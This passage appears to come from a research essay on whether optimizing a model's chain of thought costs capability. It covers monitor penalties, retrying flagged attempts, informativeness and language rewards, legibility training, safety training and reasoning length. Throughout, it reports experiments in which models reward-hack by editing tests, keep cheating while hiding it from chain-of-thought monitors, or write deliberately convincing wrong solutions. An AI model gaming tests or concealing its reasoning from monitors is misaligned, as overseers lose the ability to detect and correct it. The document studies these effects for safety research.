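$$R(y)\,\big(1 - F(c)\big)$$

where $F(c)$ is 1 if the monitor flags the chain of thought and 0 if it doesn't. This is a product instead of the sum $R(y) + \lambda S(c)$, but the reward still depends on what the reasoning contains, so the chain of thought counts as optimized.

The penalized agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline throughout training and cheated less overall, but the monitor became almost useless for finding the cheating that remained. Baker and colleagues plot the gain in genuine solutions over training but give no number for it, so the experiment shows the direction of the performance gap $\Delta$ but not its size.

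The update rule for reinforcement learning explains why such a penalty can help. Suppose that, of an agent's eight attempts at a task, two fix the code, four edit the tests, and two fail. Without the penalty, six attempts earn a reward and the baseline is 6/8. If the monitor flags all four cheats, only two earn a reward and the baseline drops to 2/8.

| Kind of attempt | Number | Weight without the penalty | Weight with the penalty |
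|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the code | 2 | +1/4 | +3/4 |
| Edits the tests | 4 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Fails | 2 | −3/4 | −1/4 |

Training now pushes three times as strongly towards fixing the code, and it makes cheating less likely instead of more likely. But if the monitor also raised a false alarm on one of the two real fixes, that fix would get a weight of −1/8 and training would discourage it.

In this example, the whole benefit comes from the four cheats that would otherwise have earned a reward. On a task where cheating earns no reward, the penalty would add only false alarms. Baker and colleagues built their tasks so that cheating was rewarded, so their result is a gain over a badly flawed outcome reward. They could have got the weights in the right-hand column without reading any reasoning, by undoing the agent's edits to the tests before computing the reward, as they already did when measuring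 cheating. The penalty is more attractive than this repair when the flaw is unknown or too hard to fix, and a monitor with a general instruction to look for cheating may still detect the model exploiting the flaw.

### Why the early gain is hard to keep

Early in training, the penalized agent solved more tasks properly than the baseline and didn't cheat any more than it did. Baker and colleagues say that if they had a measure of cheating as good as theirs for every environment, they could have stopped training before the monitor lost its value and kept an agent that was more capable and just as safe.

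Most tasks have no such measure, so the developer sees only how often the monitor raises a flag. If the agent cheats on a share $h$ of attempts and the monitor flags a share $q$ of those cheats (its recall), the flag rate is $hq$, ignoring false alarms. A flag rate of 2% could mean that the agent cheats 2% of the time and the monitor catches every cheat, or that the agent cheats 40% of the time and the monitor catches one cheat in twenty. The developer should continue in the first case but should already have stopped in the second.

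To tell these cases apart, the developer needs an estimate of $h$ that doesn't come from the monitor. If it has a cheap and reliable one, it can build that into the outcome reward and doesn't need the penalty. Stopping early therefore makes most sense when the reliable measure is expensive, such as an occasional expert audit of a few hundred attempts. Even this may not work for long, since Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will become more complex as models improve and that training will spread to more varied domains, which would also make audits harder.

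A developer could also mix a few trap tasks into training and use them to judge whether the monitor still works on all the other tasks. But Baker and colleagues leave open whether the monitor would lose its value at the same rate in every environment. If the rates differ, the monitor could fail in one environment before trap tasks in another reveal a problem.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that the penalty's benefit lasts longer on some tasks than on others. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, applied a similar penalty to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One environment used short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. The model saw two tests for each problem and was rewarded for passing them, while a hidden third test caught code that worked only for the visible two. The researchers had first fine-tuned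 the model on examples of such code to make sure it would try to cheat. With the penalty, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then went back to cheating.

That is a little over a quarter of the run. In the OpenAI experiment, the trouble also began about a quarter of the way in. This timing is not a general rule, because the penalty did less in the other two environments that Anwar and colleagues tried. One used hard math problems whose scoring wrongly accepted any negative number, and the other involved translating theorems into Lean. In both, the penalty slowed the growth of cheating but didn't reverse it, and the monitor was already losing accuracy in runs with no penalty. A developer who had found a safe stopping point on the Python problems could not have used it in these environments.

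### Discarding flagged attempts instead

The developer can also leave training unchanged and use the monitor at run time. If the monitor flags the reasoning in an attempt, the system discards that attempt and has the agent try again. Like picking the best of several answers, this puts no optimization pressure on the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues simulated this method with up to 32 attempts per task.

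The main cost is the extra attempts. Suppose the monitor accepts each attempt with probability $p$, independently of the others. The system makes the $k$-th attempt only if the monitor has rejected all $k-1$ attempts before it, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of attempts $N$:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \sum_{k=1}^{32} (1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^{32}}{p}$$

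The chance that the monitor rejects all 32 attempts, so that the user gets nothing, is $(1-p)^{32}$.

| Acceptance rate $p$ | Expected attempts | Chance of no accepted attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | negligible |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | about 1 in 4 billion |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 3.4% |
| 0.02 | 23.8 | 52% |

At $p = 0.5$ the developer pays for an average of two attempts per task, and at $p = 0.1$ for almost ten, plus a monitor run on each attempt. Estimating this cost from the average acceptance rate can miss much of it. If the monitor accepts 90% of attempts on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, the average rate is 50%, but the system makes an average of 5.4 attempts per task instead of 2.

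The acceptance rate also depends on training. Without false alarms it is $p = 1 - hq$, so an agent that cheats often and openly needs many attempts to produce one that the monitor accepts. By the middle of training, the baseline agent often used up all 32 attempts without an acceptance. If this happens half the time on a task, the acceptance rate for that task is only about 2%.

Discarding flagged attempts and retrying can recover a good deal of performance when the agent cheats at a moderate rate. For example, an agent might fix the code in 20% of its attempts, cheat in 60% and fail in 20%. If the monitor catches every cheat, it accepts 40% of attempts, and half of those are real fixes. Retrying until an attempt is accepted raises the user's chance of getting a real fix from 20% to 50%, but uses 2.5 times as much inference compute on average. If the monitor catches only 95% of the cheats,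 the chance is 47%, and about 7% of accepted attempts are cheats.

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, discarding flagged attempts didn't recover the full benefit of the penalty. Early in training, when both agents could discard flagged attempts, the penalized agent still produced more genuine solutions than the baseline, and the two delivered cheats at the same rate. This is likely partly because the baseline agent had spent some of its training learning to cheat, and discarding the cheats afterwards doesn't make up for the practice at fixing code that it missed. In theory, the penalty and discarding have the same objective, but Baker and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning may not reach the same result, so only experiments can show which works better. About a quarter of the way into training, the penalized agent's rate of delivered cheats began to rise rapidly, while the rate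 for the baseline agent with discarding stayed low.

An agent trained on repaired tasks should cheat less, so the monitor should reject fewer of its attempts. A developer that repairs the flaws it can find and discards flagged attempts for the rest would therefore lose much less capability than the baseline agent's record suggests. But retrying one attempt at a time makes users wait, and running several at once uses compute on attempts that may be unnecessary. The method also works only if the system can undo an attempt, which is easy for changes to a copy of a codebase but impossible for an email the agent has sent.

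### When a reward on the reasoning does no harm

All this assumes that the developer has to choose between scoring the reasoning and keeping it useful to a monitor. If some scores don't make it less useful to a monitor, the developer could use those and give up only the rest. Keeping a model monitorable would then sacrifice less capability than leaving its chain of thought entirely unoptimized.

One way to predict the harm is to check whether a chain of thought that earns a high reward $S(c)$ can also accurately describe the computation that earns a high output reward $R(y)$. The output reward depends on results, so it shapes the computation that the model carries out, while $S(c)$ acts directly only on the words in the chain of thought.

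| Relation between the rewards | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Text that scores well leads the model to computations that also improve its output | A reward for logically valid steps |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the computation accurately | A reward for writing in capital letters |
| In conflict | No text that scores well can describe the computation that earns the output reward | A penalty for reasoning about cheating, on tasks where cheating passes the tests |

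Researchers tested this classification on two tasks, in which a model either tracked a series of coin flips or planted a backdoor in code. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the aligned and orthogonal ones. Models also found the conflicting rewards harder to learn, apparently because they strongly tend to reason openly and need a lot of pressure to stop. This difficulty may be why some earlier experiments found no damage from training on the reasoning.

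These tests measured monitorability, not capability, but they are relevant to how much capability is lost by leaving chain of thought unoptimized, because rewards for correct reasoning steps would normally count as aligned. If the classification holds up in large training runs, a developer could gain whatever capability those rewards add with little or no loss of monitorability.

The classification is hard to apply because it depends on both rewards. A step reward is aligned with an outcome reward that only a real solution can earn. If the tests have a flaw, however, the easiest way to pass them may be a cheat whose steps the grader would mark down, and the same step reward is then partly in conflict with the outcome reward. To classify the pair correctly, the developer would need to know about the flaw in advance, but OpenAI found the flaws in its frontier run only after the model had started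 to exploit them.

The classification is even less useful for the monitor penalty. On tasks where cheating never earns the outcome reward, the penalty does not conflict with that reward, but it also has almost nothing to improve. The penalty raises performance by taking the reward away from successful cheats, so it helps on the tasks where the two rewards conflict. The gain that Baker and colleagues found therefore came from a conflicting pair of rewards, which the classification marks as risky.

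Conflicting rewards can also make a model worse at its task. Anwar and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on equations such as $32u + 4 = 3044$, which models of that size can solve only by writing out the steps. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model got almost all of them right. The researchers then added a reward for chains of thought that led a monitor to predict a wrong answer, and accuracy fell to about 60%. Part of the drop came from arithmetic that the model stopped writing out and couldn't do reliably otherwise. No developer would want this artificial reward, but the experiment shows that optimizing the chain of thought can itself reduce capability.

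### Penalizing only the output

A developer can try to discourage bad behaviour without scoring the reasoning by penalizing only the output, using a monitor that never sees the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) reports that this can still make the reasoning less informative. Part of the problem is the spillover from answers to reasoning that Korbak and colleagues warned about.

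The rest comes from the order in which a model writes. Each token depends on the ones before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe output more likely. When a safe output scores well, the update also reinforces that reasoning.

In principle, a developer can block this second route by applying the two parts of the reward to different parts of the text. Let $P(y)$ be the penalty on the output, with its own baseline $b_P$. The update becomes

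$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R(y) - b)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big) - (P(y) - b_P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\Big]$$

The task reward still shapes both the reasoning and the output, but the penalty acts directly only on the output. Some of the penalty's effect could still spill over to the reasoning.

The ICLR paper introduces one mitigation for each problem and reports a Pareto improvement over regular training in monitorability and task performance, which means that at least one of them improved and neither got worse. Because the comparison is between ways of supervising outputs, the result suggests that a developer with $\lambda = 0$ can sometimes make its models easier to monitor without losing performance. For the same reason, it doesn't show how much performance a direct reward on the reasoning would have added.

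### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Some rewards on the chain of thought aim to raise monitorability itself. The simplest would pay the model whenever a monitor's verdict on its reasoning turns out to be right, but this needs the true answer for every attempt. Bakker and Anwar cite earlier work in which such rewards brought only limited and inconsistent gains. The mutual-information reward, which needs no labels, works as follows in its basic form:

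1. The model makes $n$ attempts at the same task, each with a chain of thought $c_i$ and an output $y_i$.
2. For each output, the training program computes how likely the model was to produce it after its own chain of thought.
3. It also computes how likely the same output would have been after each of the $n$ chains of thought, and takes the average.
4. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, divided by the length of the output $|y_i|$.

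$$S(c_i) = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, c_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, c_k)\right]$$

Suppose there are four attempts and the output is a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after those from the other three attempts, the average is 0.3 and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. If it has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, because its own chain of thought makes the output no more likely than the others do.

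Anwar and colleagues added this reward to the task reward and the monitor penalty. The model stopped cheating on the Python problems during training and never started on the mathematics problems. In the Lean environment, it cheated less but didn't stop. On the Python and mathematics problems, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the researchers rewarded correct verdicts using the true labels. This suggests that combining a monitor penalty with a reward for informative reasoning might preserve some of the penalty's benefit for longer, though the largest model in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters.

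The effect on accuracy was less consistent. In one check, Anwar and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Python problems with a reward that used all three tests and no monitor penalty. Adding the mutual-information reward could reduce the share of problems the model solved, though careful tuning removed most of the loss. In other runs with this model, too strong a reward led to degenerate outputs that sometimes contained no code.

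They also trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, on graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. It reached 81.6% accuracy under the mutual-information objective, almost 10 points below the 91.4% it reached under the task reward alone. But when the prompt described how the mutual-information reward worked, accuracy was 90.0% under the mutual-information objective and 89.8% under the task reward alone. It isn't clear why the prompt should close the gap, and the first comparison may partly reflect chance differences between runs.

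Bakker and Anwar changed the method in ways that should protect capability. They apply it as a separate stage after the main training, with no task reward. The training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, and a limit, $\epsilon$, restricts how much the model can change its outputs after a given chain of thought. They tested the method on an ordinary copy of GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning had not been degraded first, and measured accuracy on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and AIME.

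| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra stage | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| After it, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 50.8% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| After it, $\epsilon = 1$ | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |

These changes are all too small to mean much. The rise of almost 3 points on AIME could easily be due to chance, since it comes from only 60 problems with four attempts each. On this evidence, training for monitorability need not reduce accuracy.

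This kind of training makes the reasoning longer. On GPQA, the average chain of thought grew from 71 sentences to 81 (14%) with the stricter limit and to 115 (62%) with the looser one, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. The training can therefore raise the cost of inference even when it doesn't reduce performance. Bakker and Anwar say that future work should test whether the gains in monitorability are compatible with concise reasoning.

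There is a similar trade-off in models already trained to be brief. When applied to a heavily compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B, the extra stage with $\epsilon = 1$ recovered 56% of the monitorability lost on GPQA but lost about a fifth of the token savings. Accuracy on AIME rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, still well below the uncompressed model's 77.9%.

Task performance improved most in a model that a monitor penalty had damaged. Bakker and Anwar started with a Qwen model that cheated on 86.3% of its attempts at the Python problems and solved 11.2% properly. After the extra stage with $\epsilon = 0.4$, it cheated on 26.6% and solved 48.6%, although the training did not reward correct code. Without the limit on how far outputs could change, it solved only 20.7%, and the results varied widely between runs.

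To find the source of the improvement, they gave the recovered model's chains of thought to the original, damaged model and had it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the problems, almost as many as the recovered model solved from the same reasoning. The damaged model could still write correct code but had mostly stopped producing the reasoning that led to it. The rise from 11.2% to 48.6% therefore shows how much of the damage the method can repair. The results for the ordinary copy of GPT-OSS-120B are a better guide to the method's effect on a healthy model.

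## Making reasoning readable and fit to show users

Reasoning can be very informative to a monitor and still be unpleasant to read. Outcome rewards do nothing to keep a chain of thought in one language, in a sensible order or within a company's usage policies. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, which was trained without a language reward, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

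Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) announced that users would see Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning. It warned that the reasoning would seem more detached and less personal than Claude's answers, and that some of it would be wrong, misleading or half-baked. Anthropic had not applied its usual character training to the reasoning, accepting a less polished product to give the model as much freedom as possible in reaching an answer. It didn't report how much this training would have reduced accuracy.

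Showing raw reasoning also raises problems with usage policies and copying by competitors, both discussed earlier. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison quotes OpenAI's reasons for hiding the reasoning of its first reasoning model: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. Rewarding readable reasoning wouldn't stop competitors from training on the text, and tidier text might make better training data. To prevent copying, companies have to hide the text whether or not they optimize it, so the risk of copying adds nothing to the capability cost of leaving it unoptimized.

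### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek's language reward for R1 is simple to compute:

$$S(c) = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward. If a right answer is worth 1 point and the target language is English, a right answer with half-English, half-Chinese reasoning scores 1.5, while a wrong answer with purely English reasoning scores 1. So a wrong answer can't outscore a right one by keeping to one language.

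The language reward can still have a large effect on problems that the model always solves, because DeepSeek's training method subtracts the average reward for a problem and then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right four times, twice with reasoning entirely in English and twice with reasoning 98% in English. The rewards are 2, 2, 1.98 and 1.98, and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the weights are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The weights would be the same if all the reasoning were in English and the last two answers were wrong, so a few stray words can matter as much as correctness does on other problems.

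DeepSeek tested its language-consistency reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency remained stable with the reward, but without it the model's reasoning drifted further from the target language as training went on. With the reward, the model scored about the same on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek plots these results without giving the numbers, so the size of the loss is unclear. It kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning, but the experiment didn't measure that preference.

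Other studies find a clearer loss when the target language is not one that the model reasons in best:

- In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained on Chinese or German problems without a language reward never kept to the training language in their reasoning. With the reward, the German model did so up to 99.9% of the time, but the rewards lowered performance.
- *Think Natively* (2025) found that rewarding accuracy alone gave the highest accuracy of the baselines it tested and a language consistency of zero. The models drifted into English because English reasoning earned more reward.
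- *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) made models reason in a chosen language without retraining them, and this often reduced accuracy. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from the language itself, since models see far more English and Chinese in training than most other languages.

This may explain why DeepSeek's performance loss was small, since its base model was trained mostly on English and Chinese text. Keeping a model from switching between those two languages should reduce performance less than making it reason in Thai.

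*Logic-RL* (2025) reports the opposite, that mixing languages significantly reduces reasoning ability. If so, a language reward might improve accuracy. But models may mix languages because a problem is hard, in which case the mixing may not cause their mistakes. *Logic-RL* suggests a similar explanation for the word "recheck", which goes with worse results, probably because it signals that the model is unsure. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation with its finding that reasoning models keep to the requested language less well as tasks get harder. Experiments that add or remove a language reward are better evidence, and in those the reward usually lowers performance.

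*Think Natively* claims to avoid the trade-off with a method called M-Thinker, which improved both consistency and accuracy. The method combines a language reward with a reward from a stronger model that judges the reasoning. However, *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker often produced poor text full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass an automatic language check. Some of the gain in consistency may therefore come from reward hacking.

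Leaving the reasoning language free can also affect the language of the answer. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena*, two small reasoning models could reason in any language but had to answer in the one requested. On the hardest problems, one model fell below 90% language consistency in six of eight languages, and the other in seven. A developer can address this by including the answer's language in $R(y)$, without scoring the reasoning.

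### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Even text in a single language can be hard to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy a model loses when its solutions have to be easy to check, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. When a model was rewarded only for correct answers, its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones. They had 45 seconds for each solution.

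To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. It has about a thousandth of the pretraining compute of the larger model, the prover.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
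3. The verifier starts again from its original weights and trains on a mixture that includes the prover's new solutions, so that the same tricks no longer fool it.
4. The cycle repeats for several rounds.

The reward they found most effective for legibility puts a high rating ahead of correctness. The table gives an example for the helpful role, with ratings measured relative to the average for a batch of solutions.

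| Solution | Verifier's rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and easy to check | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Incorrect but convincing | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Correct but hard to check | −0.6 | −1 |
| Incorrect and unconvincing | −0.6 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier can't follow gets a lower reward than a convincing mistake, so training discourages the prover from using methods that usually work but are hard to explain. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well, possibly because they hadn't tuned it enough.

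By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the original model's. OpenAI says this training achieved half the accuracy gain of rewarding correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% with this training and 80% with rewards for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax.

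The 20-point gap probably overstates what a reasoning model would lose. The prover's working was also the solution people checked, whereas a reasoning model can work things out in its chain of thought and then write a clean solution. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their result too pessimistic. Using the same weights for the helpful and sneaky roles may also have contributed to the gap. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because the same network was learning to write convincing mistakes.

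They suggested using a second model to turn the working into a readable solution. Kim and Lee later tried this on a smaller scale, training one copy of Llama-2-7B to solve grade-school problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The rewritten solution had to keep the original answer, even if it was wrong.

| Llama-2-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
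| Trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

Separating the two jobs removed almost all of the accuracy loss, but it required running a second model of the same size. The comparison may overstate the translator's benefit, because the single model had to write a checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they noticed that the text became shorter and more structured.

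In these studies, models keep more of their capability when developers leave the reasoning alone. If $S(c)$ rewards readability and $P$ measures accuracy, the performance gap $\Delta$ is negative, at about −20 points for Kirchner and colleagues and slightly below zero for DeepSeek on coding. The developer loses readability, which would affect $\Delta$ only if $P$ measured product quality. This advantage doesn't offset what a developer gives up by not rewarding correct steps, since a developer willing to score the reasoning could reward correct steps and ignore readability.

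### Safety training that includes the reasoning

A company that shows users raw reasoning also has to keep harmful content out of it. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that R1 writes after reasoning, to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. The safety model scored the reasoning too, so its reward was another form of $S(c)$. DeepSeek had trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

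In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests affects its accuracy. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of reasoning followed by an answer, and compared two datasets. SafeChain contained long chains of thought, while DirectRefusal used the same short reasoning for every request, followed by a refusal. They averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

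| s1.1-32B | Accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer but left its accuracy below the 40.8% scored by Qwen-32B-Instruct, the non-reasoning model that s1.1's developers had started from. The model seems to have mostly stopped reasoning, including on mathematics problems. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

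The results varied between models. SafeChain reduced the GPQA accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 only from 55.6% to 54.5%, a difference of two questions if the test had 198, as the percentages suggest. Huang and colleagues think the loss was small because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model and resembled what this model already wrote. But the model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer. Huang and colleagues note that SafeChain's creators had reported better reasoning on some benchmarks, so it is disputed whether SafeChain harms reasoning or improves it.

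These figures don't isolate how much accuracy is lost by training the reasoning to be safe. Both datasets changed both the reasoning and the answers, and the study had no version that trained only the answers. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, so its measure has the same limitation. A developer that leaves the chain of thought unoptimized still has to teach its model to refuse, and some of the lost accuracy may come from that. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples is also a cruder method than adding a safety score to a long reinforcement learning run.

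Researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one project that took its safety examples from an existing reasoning model and another that froze the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter safety reasoning gives a better balance between safety and accuracy, which suggests that brevity alone does not explain why DirectRefusal did badly. *SAVeR$^2$* aims to improve safety without harming general capability. It first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples and trains on several automatically checkable rewards. If methods like these work, safety training on the reasoning would reduce accuracy less, and a developer would gain less by skipping it.

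A company can also filter the reasoning it displays. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning contained potentially harmful material, such as material about cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, Anthropic planned to encrypt that part and tell the user the rest was unavailable. The model could still use the hidden passage to reach a harmless answer. Filtering avoids any loss of accuracy from training, but users see an incomplete explanation.

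### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

Anthropic later switched to summaries. *Building with extended thinking*, its guide for developers, explains that for Claude 4 models, a different model summarizes the reasoning as it arrives. The reasoning model never receives the summary. A summary can put mixed or disordered reasoning into plain language and leave out forbidden material.

The extra computation is probably small. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and the summarizer writes 500. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, and the summarizer costs a tenth as much per token as the main model, the summary costs

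$$0.1 \times (0.2 \times 10{,}000 + 500) = 250$$

tokens' worth of the main model's output, or 2.5% of the cost of the reasoning. A summarizer as expensive as the main model would add 25%. These prices are only for illustration. Anthropic charges customers for the full reasoning but not for the summary, and describes the added delay as minimal without giving a figure.

Customers can also choose to receive no reasoning, which is the default for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The answer then starts to appear sooner because the system doesn't have to send the reasoning first, but the customer still pays for every reasoning token.

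A summary can be wrong or leave out details a user needs. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3 mini models thought process* (2025), a news report, says that OpenAI's early summaries sometimes contained errors and that visible steps can help users see when a model is on the wrong track. Developers also use the reasoning to find out why a prompt isn't working. To help with this, Anthropic makes the first few lines of the summary more detailed on most Claude 4 models, and it asks customers who need the full text to contact its sales team.

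Hiding reasoning also makes software harder to build. The developer Goedecke argues that OpenAI's older chat interface works poorly with its reasoning models because it can't pass along their hidden reasoning, and that OpenAI introduced a new interface to get around this. Anthropic handles the problem by sending an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer's program returns unchanged on the next turn. This extra engineering comes from keeping the text secret, so a company that hid optimized reasoning from competitors would need it too.

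How much this matters to users is unclear. When Anthropic decided to show raw reasoning in 2025, it argued that users would find answers easier to understand and check, that researchers could look for signs of deception, and that the reasoning was interesting to read. Neither Anthropic nor the news report on OpenAI's summaries gave measurements of what users gained. The closest evidence is the checking test by Kirchner and colleagues, but it measured paid evaluators' ability to judge short mathematics solutions, not whether ordinary users get more from a product that shows its reasoning.

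Summaries protect the reasoning from optimization only if the developer is careful about how it uses feedback on them. Suppose users rate the summaries and the developer adds those ratings to the reasoning model's reward. If $g(c)$ is the summary of a chain of thought and $U$ is the rating, the reward now contains

$$S(c) = U(g(c))$$

and the chain of thought is no longer unoptimized. Reasoning that leads to pleasant summaries becomes more common. If users dislike summaries that mention doubts or shortcuts, for example, training could teach the model to leave those out of its reasoning. The developer can avoid this by using the ratings to train only the summarizer, though it would then have to make sure that the summaries remain accurate as well as pleasant.

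Feedback on the final answer alone can also hurt performance. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward did not depend on the reasoning, but in one run it kept rising while results on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, got worse. DeepSeek therefore used its preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

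## Shortening the reasoning to save tokens

A developer may also want to score the chain of thought to save money, usually with a length penalty, a reward term that falls as the reasoning gets longer. A developer that leaves the chain of thought unoptimized can't use this penalty, so its models may write more than their tasks need. The loss depends on what the extra tokens cost and how many of them the developer could remove in other ways.

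### What a long chain of thought costs

Providers usually charge one price for tokens that a model reads and a higher one for tokens that it writes, and they count reasoning as writing. The price of a task is then

$$\text{price} = p_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,(n_c + n_y)$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$, $n_c$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of tokens in the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.

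Suppose a model reads 2,000 tokens, reasons for 10,000 and answers in 1,000, at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The task costs $0.228, including $0.20 for the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning to 6,000 tokens saves 4,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.08, or 35% of the bill. At a million tasks a day, the saving is $80,000 a day.

Customers would save $80,000 a day at list price, but the provider's savings depend on what it spends to produce the tokens. If producing a token costs a quarter of the list price, the provider's costs fall by $20,000 a day while its revenue falls by $80,000, unless lower bills attract more business. If customers pay a flat monthly fee instead, the provider keeps the whole $20,000. Arora and Zanette (2025) point out in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* that high inference costs could force even a large company to run at a loss to match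 a competitor's offer.

The saving can be larger for agents. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions and writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each. It writes 10,000 tokens in all, but if the system keeps earlier reasoning in the context, the agent also rereads a total of 95,000 tokens. At $4 per million tokens, the rereading costs $0.38, nearly twice as much as the writing, though providers often discount text that a model has recently read. Long reasoning also fills the context window, which limits how much the agent can take into account at once.

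Longer reasoning also takes more time and memory. At 100 tokens per second, a user waits 100 seconds for 10,000 tokens of reasoning and 60 seconds for 6,000. A transformer stores some numbers for every token (the KV cache), so its memory use grows in proportion to the length. It also compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Shortening the reasoning from 10,000 tokens to 6,000 reduces the cache it needs by 40% and the comparisons among its tokens by 64%.

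### Why outcome rewards leave extra reasoning in place

An outcome reward $R(y)$ is the same whether a model reaches the right answer in 2,000 tokens or in 10,000. If checking the work a second time raises the chance of success from 90% to 90.1%, training tends to make the second check more common, even if it doubles the number of tokens used. The reward doesn't systematically reinforce reasoning that neither helps nor hurts, but it doesn't remove it either.

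Reasoning models can write far more than an easy question needs. Arora and Zanette asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate R1's reasoning, "How much is 1+1?", and it wrote more than a page. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote 5,560 tokens per problem on MATH-500, although ordinary language models can solve many of those problems in under 1,000. On one problem, a model used 453 tokens just to work out what the question was asking.

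But outcome rewards don't always make reasoning longer. Arora and Zanette trained the distilled models further on outcomes alone, and the models' reasoning on MATH and AIME became shorter. They suggest this happened because the models had only imitated R1 and never gone through reinforcement learning themselves, or because the training problems were too easy.

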